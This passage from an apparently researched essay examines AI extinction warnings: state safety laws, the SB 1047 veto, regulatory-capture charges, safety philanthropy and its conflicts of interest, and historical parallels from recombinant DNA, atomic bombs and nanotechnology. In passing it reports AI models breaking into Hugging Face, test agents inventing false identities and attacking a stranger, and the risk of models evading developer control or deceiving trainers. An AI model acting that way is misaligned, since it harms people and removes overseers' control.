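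The Pentagon rejected the warning, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Trump invited technology executives to the White House on 29 September and said afterwards that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. He then announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The warnings probably forced him to respond, because a president who thinks the danger is a hoax would have had little need for a constitution or a task force, but they did not get him to accept binding rules.

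In September, Amodei also called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk. In November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. By early December neither his plan nor Sanders's ban had become law.

The binding American rules on catastrophic AI risk come from three state laws, all passed before September 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, will be the first to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

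These laws are the best evidence that the warnings of 2023 had a lasting effect. SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control among the catastrophic risks that companies must plan for. Voters' worries about jobs or deepfakes would not have produced that clause. The Center for AI Safety's political arm also co-sponsored a stronger bill that California considered in 2024. One can trace the statement's influence on the law through the people who wrote bills and lobbied for them.

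### Regulatory capture

Sacks thinks companies want such rules for their own benefit. Axios reported in December 2026 that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape their own regulation to suit themselves. He made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025, when he accused it of fear-mongering.

Amodei's plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

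Heavy rules can help large companies. Suppose assessments, audits and lawyers cost any developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and 20% for one with $100 million. The European Union's privacy law offers some evidence. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after it took effect in 2018, websites used fewer outside technology suppliers, and Google gained share from its smaller competitors. A power to block training might harm competition more than paperwork does, because regulators could stop a newcomer from building what Anthropic has already built.

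New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it costs start-ups nothing until they reach that size. A waiting period would hurt the leader most if only the leader had to wait, since rivals could use the time to catch up. If every company had to wait when it reached the same level, the leader would keep its lead. Sacks's charge is therefore plausible for some versions of Amodei's plan and wrong for others.

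Most large AI companies have opposed heavy rules, which suggests they don't expect to profit from them. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate to license powerful models, but *Time* reported a month later that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften their AI law. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's stronger bill. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to spend against strict state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator behind the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own committees.

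Anthropic is the main exception. It endorsed SB 53 and in early 2026 gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. The opposition of OpenAI and Meta is strong evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole spreads fear to get itself regulated. It does not show that Anthropic's support is disinterested, because one company could still profit from rules that its rivals dislike.

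Companies can also capture policy by keeping rules weak. When the draft order of May 2026 proposed a 90-day review, Sacks and AI companies were on the same side, and the final version requested 30 days. An agreement by executives to police themselves fits the definition of capture at least as well as a law that lets outsiders block their training runs. Who writes the tests and who can enforce them are better signs of capture than what companies say about extinction.

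### What dismissal did to SB 1047

Some prominent researchers opposed the stronger Californian bill, SB 1047, and the warnings behind it. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and face legal action by the state if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter in favour of it.

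LeCun said the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk. Ng argued that it would damage open-source AI by making developers responsible for what other people did with their models. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford scientist whose image database helped start the deep learning boom, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that the bill would hurt universities, small companies and open-source work. Of the three, only LeCun opposed the bill by dismissing the risk, while Li objected to the bill as a remedy. She too had an interest, since Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up while campaigning against the bill.

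Politicians used both kinds of objection. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms such as misinformation and discrimination. Nancy Pelosi, the most powerful Democrat in the state's delegation, cited Li when she publicly opposed the bill. The legislature passed it anyway, by large majorities. In September Newsom told an audience in San Francisco that he had to distinguish between demonstrable and hypothetical risks, and on 29 September he vetoed the bill.

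The researchers' opposition was far from the only reason for the veto. Some of California's richest companies had lobbied the governor, whose national ambitions gave him good reason to listen to Pelosi. No one can say whether he would have signed the bill if LeCun and Li had kept quiet. But the disagreement among researchers gave him a scientific justification for a veto that might otherwise have looked like a favour to donors.

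In his veto message, Newsom agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" rather than adopting LeCun's view that there was nothing to regulate. He complained that the bill selected models by size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked Li and two other experts to lead a group on what California should do. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection and an incident reporting system. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, contains all of these and drops the shutdown requirement. Li's criticism of the remedy clearly influenced the law California eventually got, while LeCun's claim helped to delay it by a year at most.

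## Who gains or loses money from warnings and dismissals?

Elon Musk's fear of AI led him to help fund both research on making it safe and a new laboratory to build it. In January 2015, days after the Future of Life Institute published its first open letter, he gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. That December he helped found OpenAI. Its backers pledged $1 billion, largely because they feared what would happen if someone less careful built advanced AI first.

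Warnings might affect philanthropy and government grants for AI safety, investment in AI companies, and funding for AI research in general. All known philanthropy for AI safety in 2026 comes to roughly 2% of what Anthropic raised in its IPO that November.

### Gifts for AI safety

Musk's gift was large for its time. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute divided about $7 million among 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main funders as of 1 November 2026, and some of their individual grants are now far larger than Musk's whole gift. Manifund is a platform for funding such projects and appears in its own list. These are the six largest funders by expected giving in 2026.

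| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What to know about the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | The 2026 figure covers catastrophic risks of all kinds |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million | An estimate; the foundation has not published its safety grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Mostly other donors' money, which Longview advises them on |
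| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | An upper limit that includes its other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | A target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Covers other causes too |

The 13 funders on Manifund's full list total roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some money is counted twice, because Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety and is listed separately for the grants it makes. Coefficient's $1 billion will also pay for work on other dangers, such as pandemics, but its public database leaves out some large AI grants, including one of $160 million. Coefficient itself reports spending $351 million in 2025 on technical AI safety, security and training new people.

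The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also funds several causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts its AI spending that year at about $29 million out of $34 million.

Giving grew a lot in 2026. The public warnings don't seem to be the main reason, since most of the big funders were already worried. Longview dates from 2018, and Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund from 2019. Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until recently, became interested about ten years ago. It gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the subject then seemed "a lot weirder", but that a low probability of a really big outcome justified the attention.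 This argument from expected loss persuaded these donors years before the letters of 2023.

There are a few signs that warnings helped attract funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement in explaining one of its 2026 grant rounds. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to AI safety six days after Coxon resigned, but his foundation had been making such grants since 2023 and had probably planned this one for some time. Even Musk's gift is a doubtful case, because he had called AI "our biggest existential threat" the October before the 2015 letter. The letter may have affected where he gave money without changing his view of the risk.

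The money now depends much more on the success of AI companies. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) predicts that the AI boom will greatly increase philanthropy. Berger told Smith that if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public and the new donors spent a tenth of their wealth each year, American charities might receive about $40 billion more a year. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company has also promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if its shareholders approve. At the offering's valuation of $1.5 trillion, that 5% is worth $75 billion on paper, about 40 times Manifund's total for 2026.

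Only part of this money will go to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions workers who lose out to AI and large donations to ordinary charities. Coefficient is also committing $4.5 billion to global health from 2026 to 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). But people who work in AI safety are already preparing for more money. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes the new fund as a bet that a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive.

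Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out a possible conflict of interest for nonprofits that investigate AI companies. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked Redwood Research, a nonprofit, to help investigate. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. If future such grants come from people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, the investigators' income will rise and fall with the value of the companies they investigate. They would have a financial reason to keep the public worried about AI, but not to call for a ban that would make those shares worthless.

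Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told VentureBeat in 2023 that worry is "in infinite supply" but research funding is not, and that the people most vocal about existential risk were already among the best funded. Funding figures support his second point. In October 2025, ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme much closer to the concerns of people who work on present harms. Its $100 million a year is about a quarter of what Coefficient alone gave in 2025. But Moskovitz and Tallinn might never have funded work on biased hiring software, so their spending on existential risk may not have taken money from research on present harms.

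### Government grants for safety research

Governments spend much less on AI safety grants, and often share the cost with private donors or with the companies whose technology is being studied. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, began in July 2025 with £15 million and has grown to over £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. At recent exchange rates, the project is about the size of Coefficient's grant to Redwood. Manifund reports that the chip maker Nvidia promised $250 million worth of computing time over five years to British safety and security research.

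The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. The programme opened before the pause letter of March 2023, so the letter cannot have caused it. NSF announced $10.9 million of awards in November 2023 and took the last applications in January 2024. NSF also runs a newer programme, AI Forge, with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It pays US universities about $1.5 million per award for one year to study how to understand and control AI systems. The deadline for its second round was 6 November 2026.

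University researchers who want to study AI's dangers can apply to their government for funding, but they often need philanthropists for larger sums. Open Philanthropy's grants include $5.4 million to an AI governance group at Oxford, $3.6 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and $885,000 to the University of Texas at Austin.

AI companies have also jointly funded outside research. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that has supported universities such as Toronto and Illinois. Manifund reports that the fund now seems to be winding down.

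### Warnings as a sales pitch

Marcus thinks each new alarm also brings more venture capital to AI companies. The writer Douglas Rushkoff made a similar charge in 2023. Team Human's *Gary Marcus* summarises Rushkoff's view that technology leaders' warnings feel like "a coordinated money grab".

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the danger may be real and that Coxon may have been sincere. But Serazio argues that extremely valuable companies need to be selling extremely powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation, so a warning can work as advertising, "intentional or not". Serazio also notes that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the March 2023 letter.

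The dates of particular investments don't fit Marcus's claim very well.

| Warning | Investment close to it | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Microsoft reportedly puts $10 billion into OpenAI | The investment, by two months |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Anthropic raises $450 million | The investment, by one week |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Amazon promises Anthropic up to $4 billion | The warning, by four months |
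| Sharma's resignation, February 2026 | Anthropic raises $30 billion | The warning, by three days, but investors were already discussing terms in January |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Anthropic goes public, raising about $81 billion | The warning, by ten weeks, but the company had already planned the offering |

Only Amazon's investment clearly came after a warning and has no known earlier plan behind it, but it had other likely causes. ChatGPT had shown that millions of people wanted these systems, and companies such as Amazon wanted customers for their computing power. Later investors could look at sales, which explain their interest much better than a resignation letter does. By February 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year.

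Anthropic's share offering is the most useful test because the September warnings were so widely read. People talked that month of a valuation as high as $2 trillion, but when the shares went on sale on 19 November, the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The Associated Press reported that the shares rose 17% on the first day. According to Fortune, they fell below the offer price within a week and were about 45% above it by 4 December. Swings this large would hide any effect of Coxon and Hubinger's posts on the price. Still, investors bought a record amount of the company's stock despite a frightening public warning from its own staff.

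These dates can't rule out a slower effect, in which years of warnings convince investors that AI is immensely powerful. But the same warnings should also make investors worry about regulation. Suppose a warning persuades them that a company's profits will be 10% higher if nobody stops it, but also that governments have a 10% chance of shutting it down. The company's value would then be 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 times what it was, a fall of 1%. Whether warnings raise or lower share prices depends on which part investors believe, and after Paris they had good reason to doubt that governments would stop any company.

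The argument is less convincing when applied to customers, who want an email assistant to be reliable as well as capable. "If AI can wipe out civilization," Serazio writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". But the agents in AISI's tests were capable enough to invent false identities and attack a stranger, and that kind of capability doesn't make an assistant reliable. Companies seem to understand the difference, and would probably advertise the risk of extinction if it attracted customers. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, with AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters.

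In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts what a technology's makers say about its power and so helps to sell it. The idea is useful for spotting lazy journalism, and it applies equally to critics who warn that AI is about to replace every lawyer. But it works as an objection only if the makers' claims are false. If AI really is becoming as powerful as they say, a critic who says so is right, even if that helps sales.

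Marcus is right about one group of investors, those who were themselves alarmed. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and their first funding round raised $124 million in 2021. Tallinn led it, and the other investors included Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the organisation now called Macroscopic. All four now back funders on Manifund's list. Together with the founding of OpenAI, this is good evidence that fear of AI has led people to fund its development. They did so because they were persuaded that a careful company should be in the lead, not because a sales pitch impressed them.

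AI companies can also raise money without frightening investors. LeCun, who calls an AI takeover science fiction, raised more than $1 billion for his company, AMI Labs, in March 2026.

### The fear of another AI winter

Older researchers have a particular reason to dislike dramatic claims about AI. The field went through two "AI winters", in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, when funding collapsed after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. Some researchers fear that alarm about extinction is another exaggeration that will lead to a loss of funding.

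In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The British government's Science Research Council later asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess it. His 1973 report found that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised.

Lighthill's main technical criticism was about the "combinatorial explosion". Many programs searched through possible sequences of steps, which worked for toy problems but not for real ones. With ten choices at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 possible sequences and a twenty-step problem has 100 billion billion. Britain then cut support for AI at all but a few universities. In the United States, an official report had already criticised machine translation in 1966, and Congress had told the Pentagon to pay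 only for research with a clear military purpose. DARPA cut back its AI programmes in the mid-1970s.

The field recovered in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Companies bought them, along with expensive computers built to run them. The systems were hard to update and made foolish mistakes when a case fell outside their rules, and by 1987 ordinary computers could do the work more cheaply. The market for the specialized machines collapsed, and DARPA cut its spending again. Senior researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky had warned colleagues in 1984 that the excitement was out of control and that disappointment would follow.

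Funders cut AI research money in both AI winters because AI seemed useless, not because it seemed too dangerous. Optimistic researchers did the damage, so the history is a poor argument for staying quiet about risk. It is a better argument against careless forecasts, including those in some warnings. Someone who warns that AI could kill everyone by 2030 is also predicting that it will be extremely capable by then. If progress stalls, that prediction and Altman's hopes of curing cancer will both look like more broken promises.

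Alarm could also reduce funding more directly if it led governments to ban some kinds of AI development. Supporters of a ban would regard that as success. They would probably also want more spending on safety research, so the loss would fall mainly on companies and on researchers trying to make AI more capable.

Private money makes the comparison with the 1970s much less exact. A handful of government agencies then paid for most AI research, so one critical report, like Lighthill's in 1973, could do great harm. The NSF now spends roughly $700 million a year on AI research, while Anthropic raised more than a hundred times as much in a single share offering. A similar report could not stop that private investment. Companies can also pay for research out of sales, which hardly any AI laboratory could do in 1973. When GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, White House officials mocked the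 forecasters, but investors kept buying.

But investors can change their minds faster than governments can. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said that the market might crash if enough people noticed that companies could not stop their systems from making things up, since "it's just a psychology thing". A crash would hurt start-ups first. It would also hurt AI safety groups, because their donors would have less money just as the warnings looked exaggerated, and funding for safety research could stay low for a long time.

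University researchers are less vulnerable to a crash but depend more on political decisions. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half while leaving its AI spending unchanged, and Congress rejected most of the cut. Two years of warnings had evidently not turned the government against AI research. Public distrust of AI scientists also seems to have only a modest effect on support for funding them.

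### What each side is paid to believe

Dietterich described the incentives more fairly than most. The day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, he told VentureBeat that organisations such as the Center and the Future of Life Institute raise money by convincing donors that the risk is real and present. He added that researchers like him raise theirs by convincing governments and companies that better AI will advance science, improve health care and strengthen national defence. He did not question anyone's sincerity. He thought his own side had delivered more, because it had produced concrete advances while the warnings remained vague. But when research prevents a disaster, there will rarely be anything so concrete to point to.

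Organizations that warn about existential risk also sometimes fund researchers who dismiss the warnings. Dietterich received $200,000 from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants for work on AI systems that detect when something is unusual. The grant didn't turn him into an alarmist, and taking a funder's money is weak evidence of sharing its opinions.

The larger effect of funding is probably on who gets to speak. Imagine 100 researchers, half of them worried about extinction. If donors pay 20 of the worried ones to talk about AI risk full time, the public will hear mostly from worried researchers, even though nobody has changed their mind or said anything insincere. The same thing happens when companies hire people who are enthusiastic about AI and send them to conferences. So the number of professionals who express an opinion is a poor measure of how good the arguments for it are.

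Work that looks independent can also have links to this money, as does the paper by Critch and Tsimerman that Gowers cited. Critch sits on the board of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds, and Coefficient has said it is giving $10 million to an institute that Tsimerman is setting up. Neither link is a reason to reject the paper's scenarios, which readers can judge for themselves. But people who discount LeCun's opinions because he owns an AI company should discount this paper's claims equally.

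The financial incentives to play down the risk are much larger in total, because strict rules could cost money for the many people who own shares in AI companies or work for them. But these incentives don't necessarily put more pressure on each person. An employee of a small nonprofit whose only donor fears extinction may find it harder to change their mind than a professor with a permanent job and some index funds.

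### Safeguards and conditions on speech

Some funders try to limit these conflicts. Coefficient invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or on defences against dangerous diseases, but in October 2026 it announced that by default it would give away any shares it received. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the shares will go straight to the foundation, which buys mosquito nets, so that Coefficient's work on AI policy stays "credibly independent". If a rule that Coefficient supports makes one of those companies rich, the proceeds from its shares will pay for nets rather than more AI policy work. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects to have invested several hundred million dollars in such companies by the end of 2027, though the future value of the shares is unknown.

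The policy doesn't cover shares that donors bought for themselves, such as the stake Moskovitz acquired in Anthropic in 2021. Press reports in 2025 said he had moved a large part of it into a nonprofit. The policy also can't remove the influence of future donors whose fortunes come from Anthropic, though Berger says, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Coefficient Giving keeps a list of companies whose shares its staff may not trade.

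Other funders set different limits. Astralis takes no money from large AI companies or their employees. Anthropic promises that nobody will use the shares in its public benefit fund for lobbying or political donations, but the promise doesn't cover the company itself, which gave $20 million to a political group in early 2026.

Funders also influence what people say. Manifund reports that the company running the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds doesn't want to work with anyone who spreads messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen the public debate about AI. In October 2026 the fund withdrew a recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements, which it called "objectionable" and "disturbing" but didn't specify.

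Refusing to pay people who advocate violence is easy to defend, but the condition about inflaming debate is much vaguer. Coxon wrote that companies were "gambling with our lives", and after 100 million views a cautious funder might well decide that this was inflammatory. Applicants who can't tell what is allowed will probably soften their wording, which Coxon accuses senior researchers of already doing. The condition may still be worth having if angry rhetoric puts people in danger, but the fund could reduce this self-censorship by publishing examples of what it would refuse.

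Money can also encourage warnings. The Future of Life Institute pays people who make videos and other media about AI, and in September 2026 it said it was prioritizing topics including loss of control. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement will fund coverage of the subject. Reporters on such grants may be independent, but readers should know who is paying them.

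In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the policy once it became public, and he kept his shares. Until then, former employees could lose a lot of money by publicly warning about the company, so the silence of others who had left was poor evidence that they felt reassured.

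Funders can also pay for arguments against their own opinions. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its thinking about AI, and several winners argued that the danger was smaller than it believed. One winner estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems will learn by default to deceive their trainers. The prizes were tiny next to the organisation's other AI grants, but they gave people a financial reason to dispute its concerns about AI.

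## What happened when other scientists warned about their own work?

Scientists in other fields warned before AI researchers did that their own work could lead to disaster. Atomic physicists did so in 1945, and biologists in 1974 and 2024. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler gave a similar warning about nanotechnology, which manipulates matter on the scale of molecules. These cases are better evidence about the effects of warnings than the AI winters are, because those followed broken promises, not talk of danger.

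### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another, making recombinant DNA. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

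The 11 signatories, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, could explain how an accident might happen. Laboratories copied the new DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. The signatories had little data on how dangerous this was, and wrote that they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

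Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted until February 1975, when well over a hundred scientists met at Asilomar, where AAAI's panel on AI would meet 34 years later. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that some notable participants objected, but the conference decided research should resume under strict guidelines. One objector was James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure who had signed the 1974 letter.

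The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in 1976 that required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria for riskier experiments and ruled out the most dangerous ones. When further research did not find the hazards people had feared, NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most of the work.

The sceptics were right about the danger. Berg accepts this, and writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented hazard to public health. But the false alarm doesn't seem to have hurt the people who raised it. Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980. Herbert Boyer, another signatory, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

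Berg thinks the episode won the public's trust because the scientists who raised the alarm had the most to gain from continuing the research. He also points out that more than a tenth of the participants at Asilomar were journalists. But he is judging his own work and cites no polls, and some people were not reassured. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up the riskier experiments at Harvard for months, and a year later members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research. None became law, probably in part because NIH already had rules in place.

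The pause also restrained only people who were willing to cooperate. At about the time of the Asilomar conference, the Soviet Union was secretly starting a programme to make biological weapons with the same techniques. Critics complained that the conference had ignored such weapons, though Berg replies that these uses were then far in the future.

### Nuclear weapons

Time's *Doomsday* compares the 1974 pause with an attempt in 1939, before the Second World War, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. A team in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie published its results anyway, and the attempt broke down for about a year.

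Leo Szilard, who had pushed hardest for secrecy in 1939, later worked in Chicago for the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. In June 1945 he and six colleagues, in a committee chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote to the Secretary of War. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) opposed a surprise atomic attack on Japan. The committee wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb first, as Wellerstein (2012) explains in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. Its members thought a surprise attack would start an arms race and might make it impossible to negotiate international control, which they saw as the only way to prevent one.

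The Franck Report had strong evidence for its physics, and a successful test five weeks later removed any doubt. Its forecast of an arms race was a political judgment, and the scientists admitted in the preamble that they could not "speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". Marcus complains of the same limitation in AI researchers. In this case, though, the scientists judged the politics well. They expected Soviet scientists to catch up within a few years, while General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it might take 20. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

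Nobody in the government called the danger imaginary. Four scientific advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the bomb, considered a demonstration. Five days after the Franck committee finished its report, they replied that they could think of none likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August, and the public did not see the report until 1946.

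Once the bomb was no longer secret, the scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the group that became the Federation of American Scientists. In 1946 they helped persuade Congress to put a civilian commission, not the army, in charge of atomic energy. But they did not get international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the American proposal, and Vaynman (2005) wrote that the same questions about controlling nuclear materials and the arms race "linger unresolved" 60 years later. Meanwhile, the American government spent far more on physics than it had before the war, because it wanted more weapons.

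Oppenheimer suffered more after his warnings than the other scientists did. In October 1949 a committee of government advisers that he chaired opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered work on the bomb anyway, and in 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, which ended his career as a government adviser. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the original charges, but the commission based its decision on his past ties to communists and on lies he had told security officers, so it is hard to say how much he suffered for the warning itself. The physicist Edward Teller, who wanted the hydrogen bomb and testified against Oppenheimer, kept his influence in Washington but lost many friends in physics. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US government cancelled the 1954 decision.

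### Nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that could build almost anything by putting molecules in exactly the right place. They might cure diseases and make goods very cheaply. But if some could copy themselves and escaped, they might spread like pollen and turn all life on Earth to dust within days. People called this the "grey goo" problem.

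Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a much wider audience with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in Wired in April 2000. He thought the breakthrough needed to build assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years", and wanted scientists to give up research on technologies that copy themselves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that such technologies were inevitable. In *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), he recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

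Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and a leading campaigner for government spending on nanotechnology, said that molecular assemblers were impossible. He argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control every atom in a chemical reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Smalley also believed that speculation about the dangers threatened public support for the field, according to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

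The two men debated this in the chemists' magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003. Drexler replied that his machines needed no such fingers, because they would position whole molecules, much as enzymes do. Smalley answered that the enzymes we know work only in water, where nobody could use them to make steel or silicon, and that pushing molecules together without something like an enzyme would usually produce the wrong reaction. Drexler said he was now thinking of small factories run by computers, with no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Smalley ended by describing essays by Houston schoolchildren who were deeply worried about nanobots, and told Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children".

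Smalley raised serious problems that Drexler had not solved in any laboratory, but he did not prove that every possible assembler would fail. In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) treat the exchange as part of a struggle over who could speak for nanotechnology, which also affected funding and legislation.

Two days after it appeared, President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. The U.S. Congress also addressed the alarming possibilities in the Act, ordering a study of responsible development that was to cover self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. It also wanted the national programme to consider how nanotechnology might help people develop AI that "exceeds human capacity".

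The feasibility study that Congress ordered covered molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves as they do in a crystal, and not Drexler's machines. The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes industry spokesman Mark Modzelewski as saying that scientists and Congress had no interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". Drexler co-founded the institute, so it had a side in the dispute. A writer in The New Atlantis complained that nearly all the money went to much more ordinary research, although some members of Congress had described something like Drexler's vision when supporting the bill.

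In *Nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler argued that a coalition of researchers had obscured the original idea, partly because they feared that public concern about its dangers would threaten their funding. The physicist Richard Jones, who worked in the field and took part in these debates, is less partisan. In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011), he agrees that the fears gave mainstream scientists a strong reason to say publicly that Drexler's vision was impossible. He also thinks it is a serious mistake that some popular histories of nanotechnology hardly mention Drexler, who made the word famous.

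The best independent assessment, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), supported neither man. It reported that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in experiments. It concluded that nobody could yet predict how capable such machines might become, and recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

Nanotechnology is the best historical case for dismissing an extreme warning. Joy's 20 years passed without an assembler. Drexler predicted that false reassurance would lead to a "destructive backlash" against the scientists, and that hasn't happened either. The field also kept its funding. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* puts total federal funding since 2001 at nearly $47 billion, including the 2026 request.

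Still, the dismissal may have made little difference to funding. President Clinton had announced the federal initiative in January 2000, before Joy's essay, and politicians wanted it for economic reasons. Joy's warning didn't stop them, so they might well have ignored Drexler's even if Smalley had not dismissed it. Smalley's approach was also safe only because nobody developed assemblers. If he had been wrong, scientists in the field would have spent years telling people not to worry about a real danger.

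Drexler also wanted development to continue despite his warning. He thought that because nanotechnology could be abused, the United States and its allies urgently needed to develop it, and he told Smalley that failing to do so would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament". OpenAI's founders reasoned in a similar way.

### Mirror life

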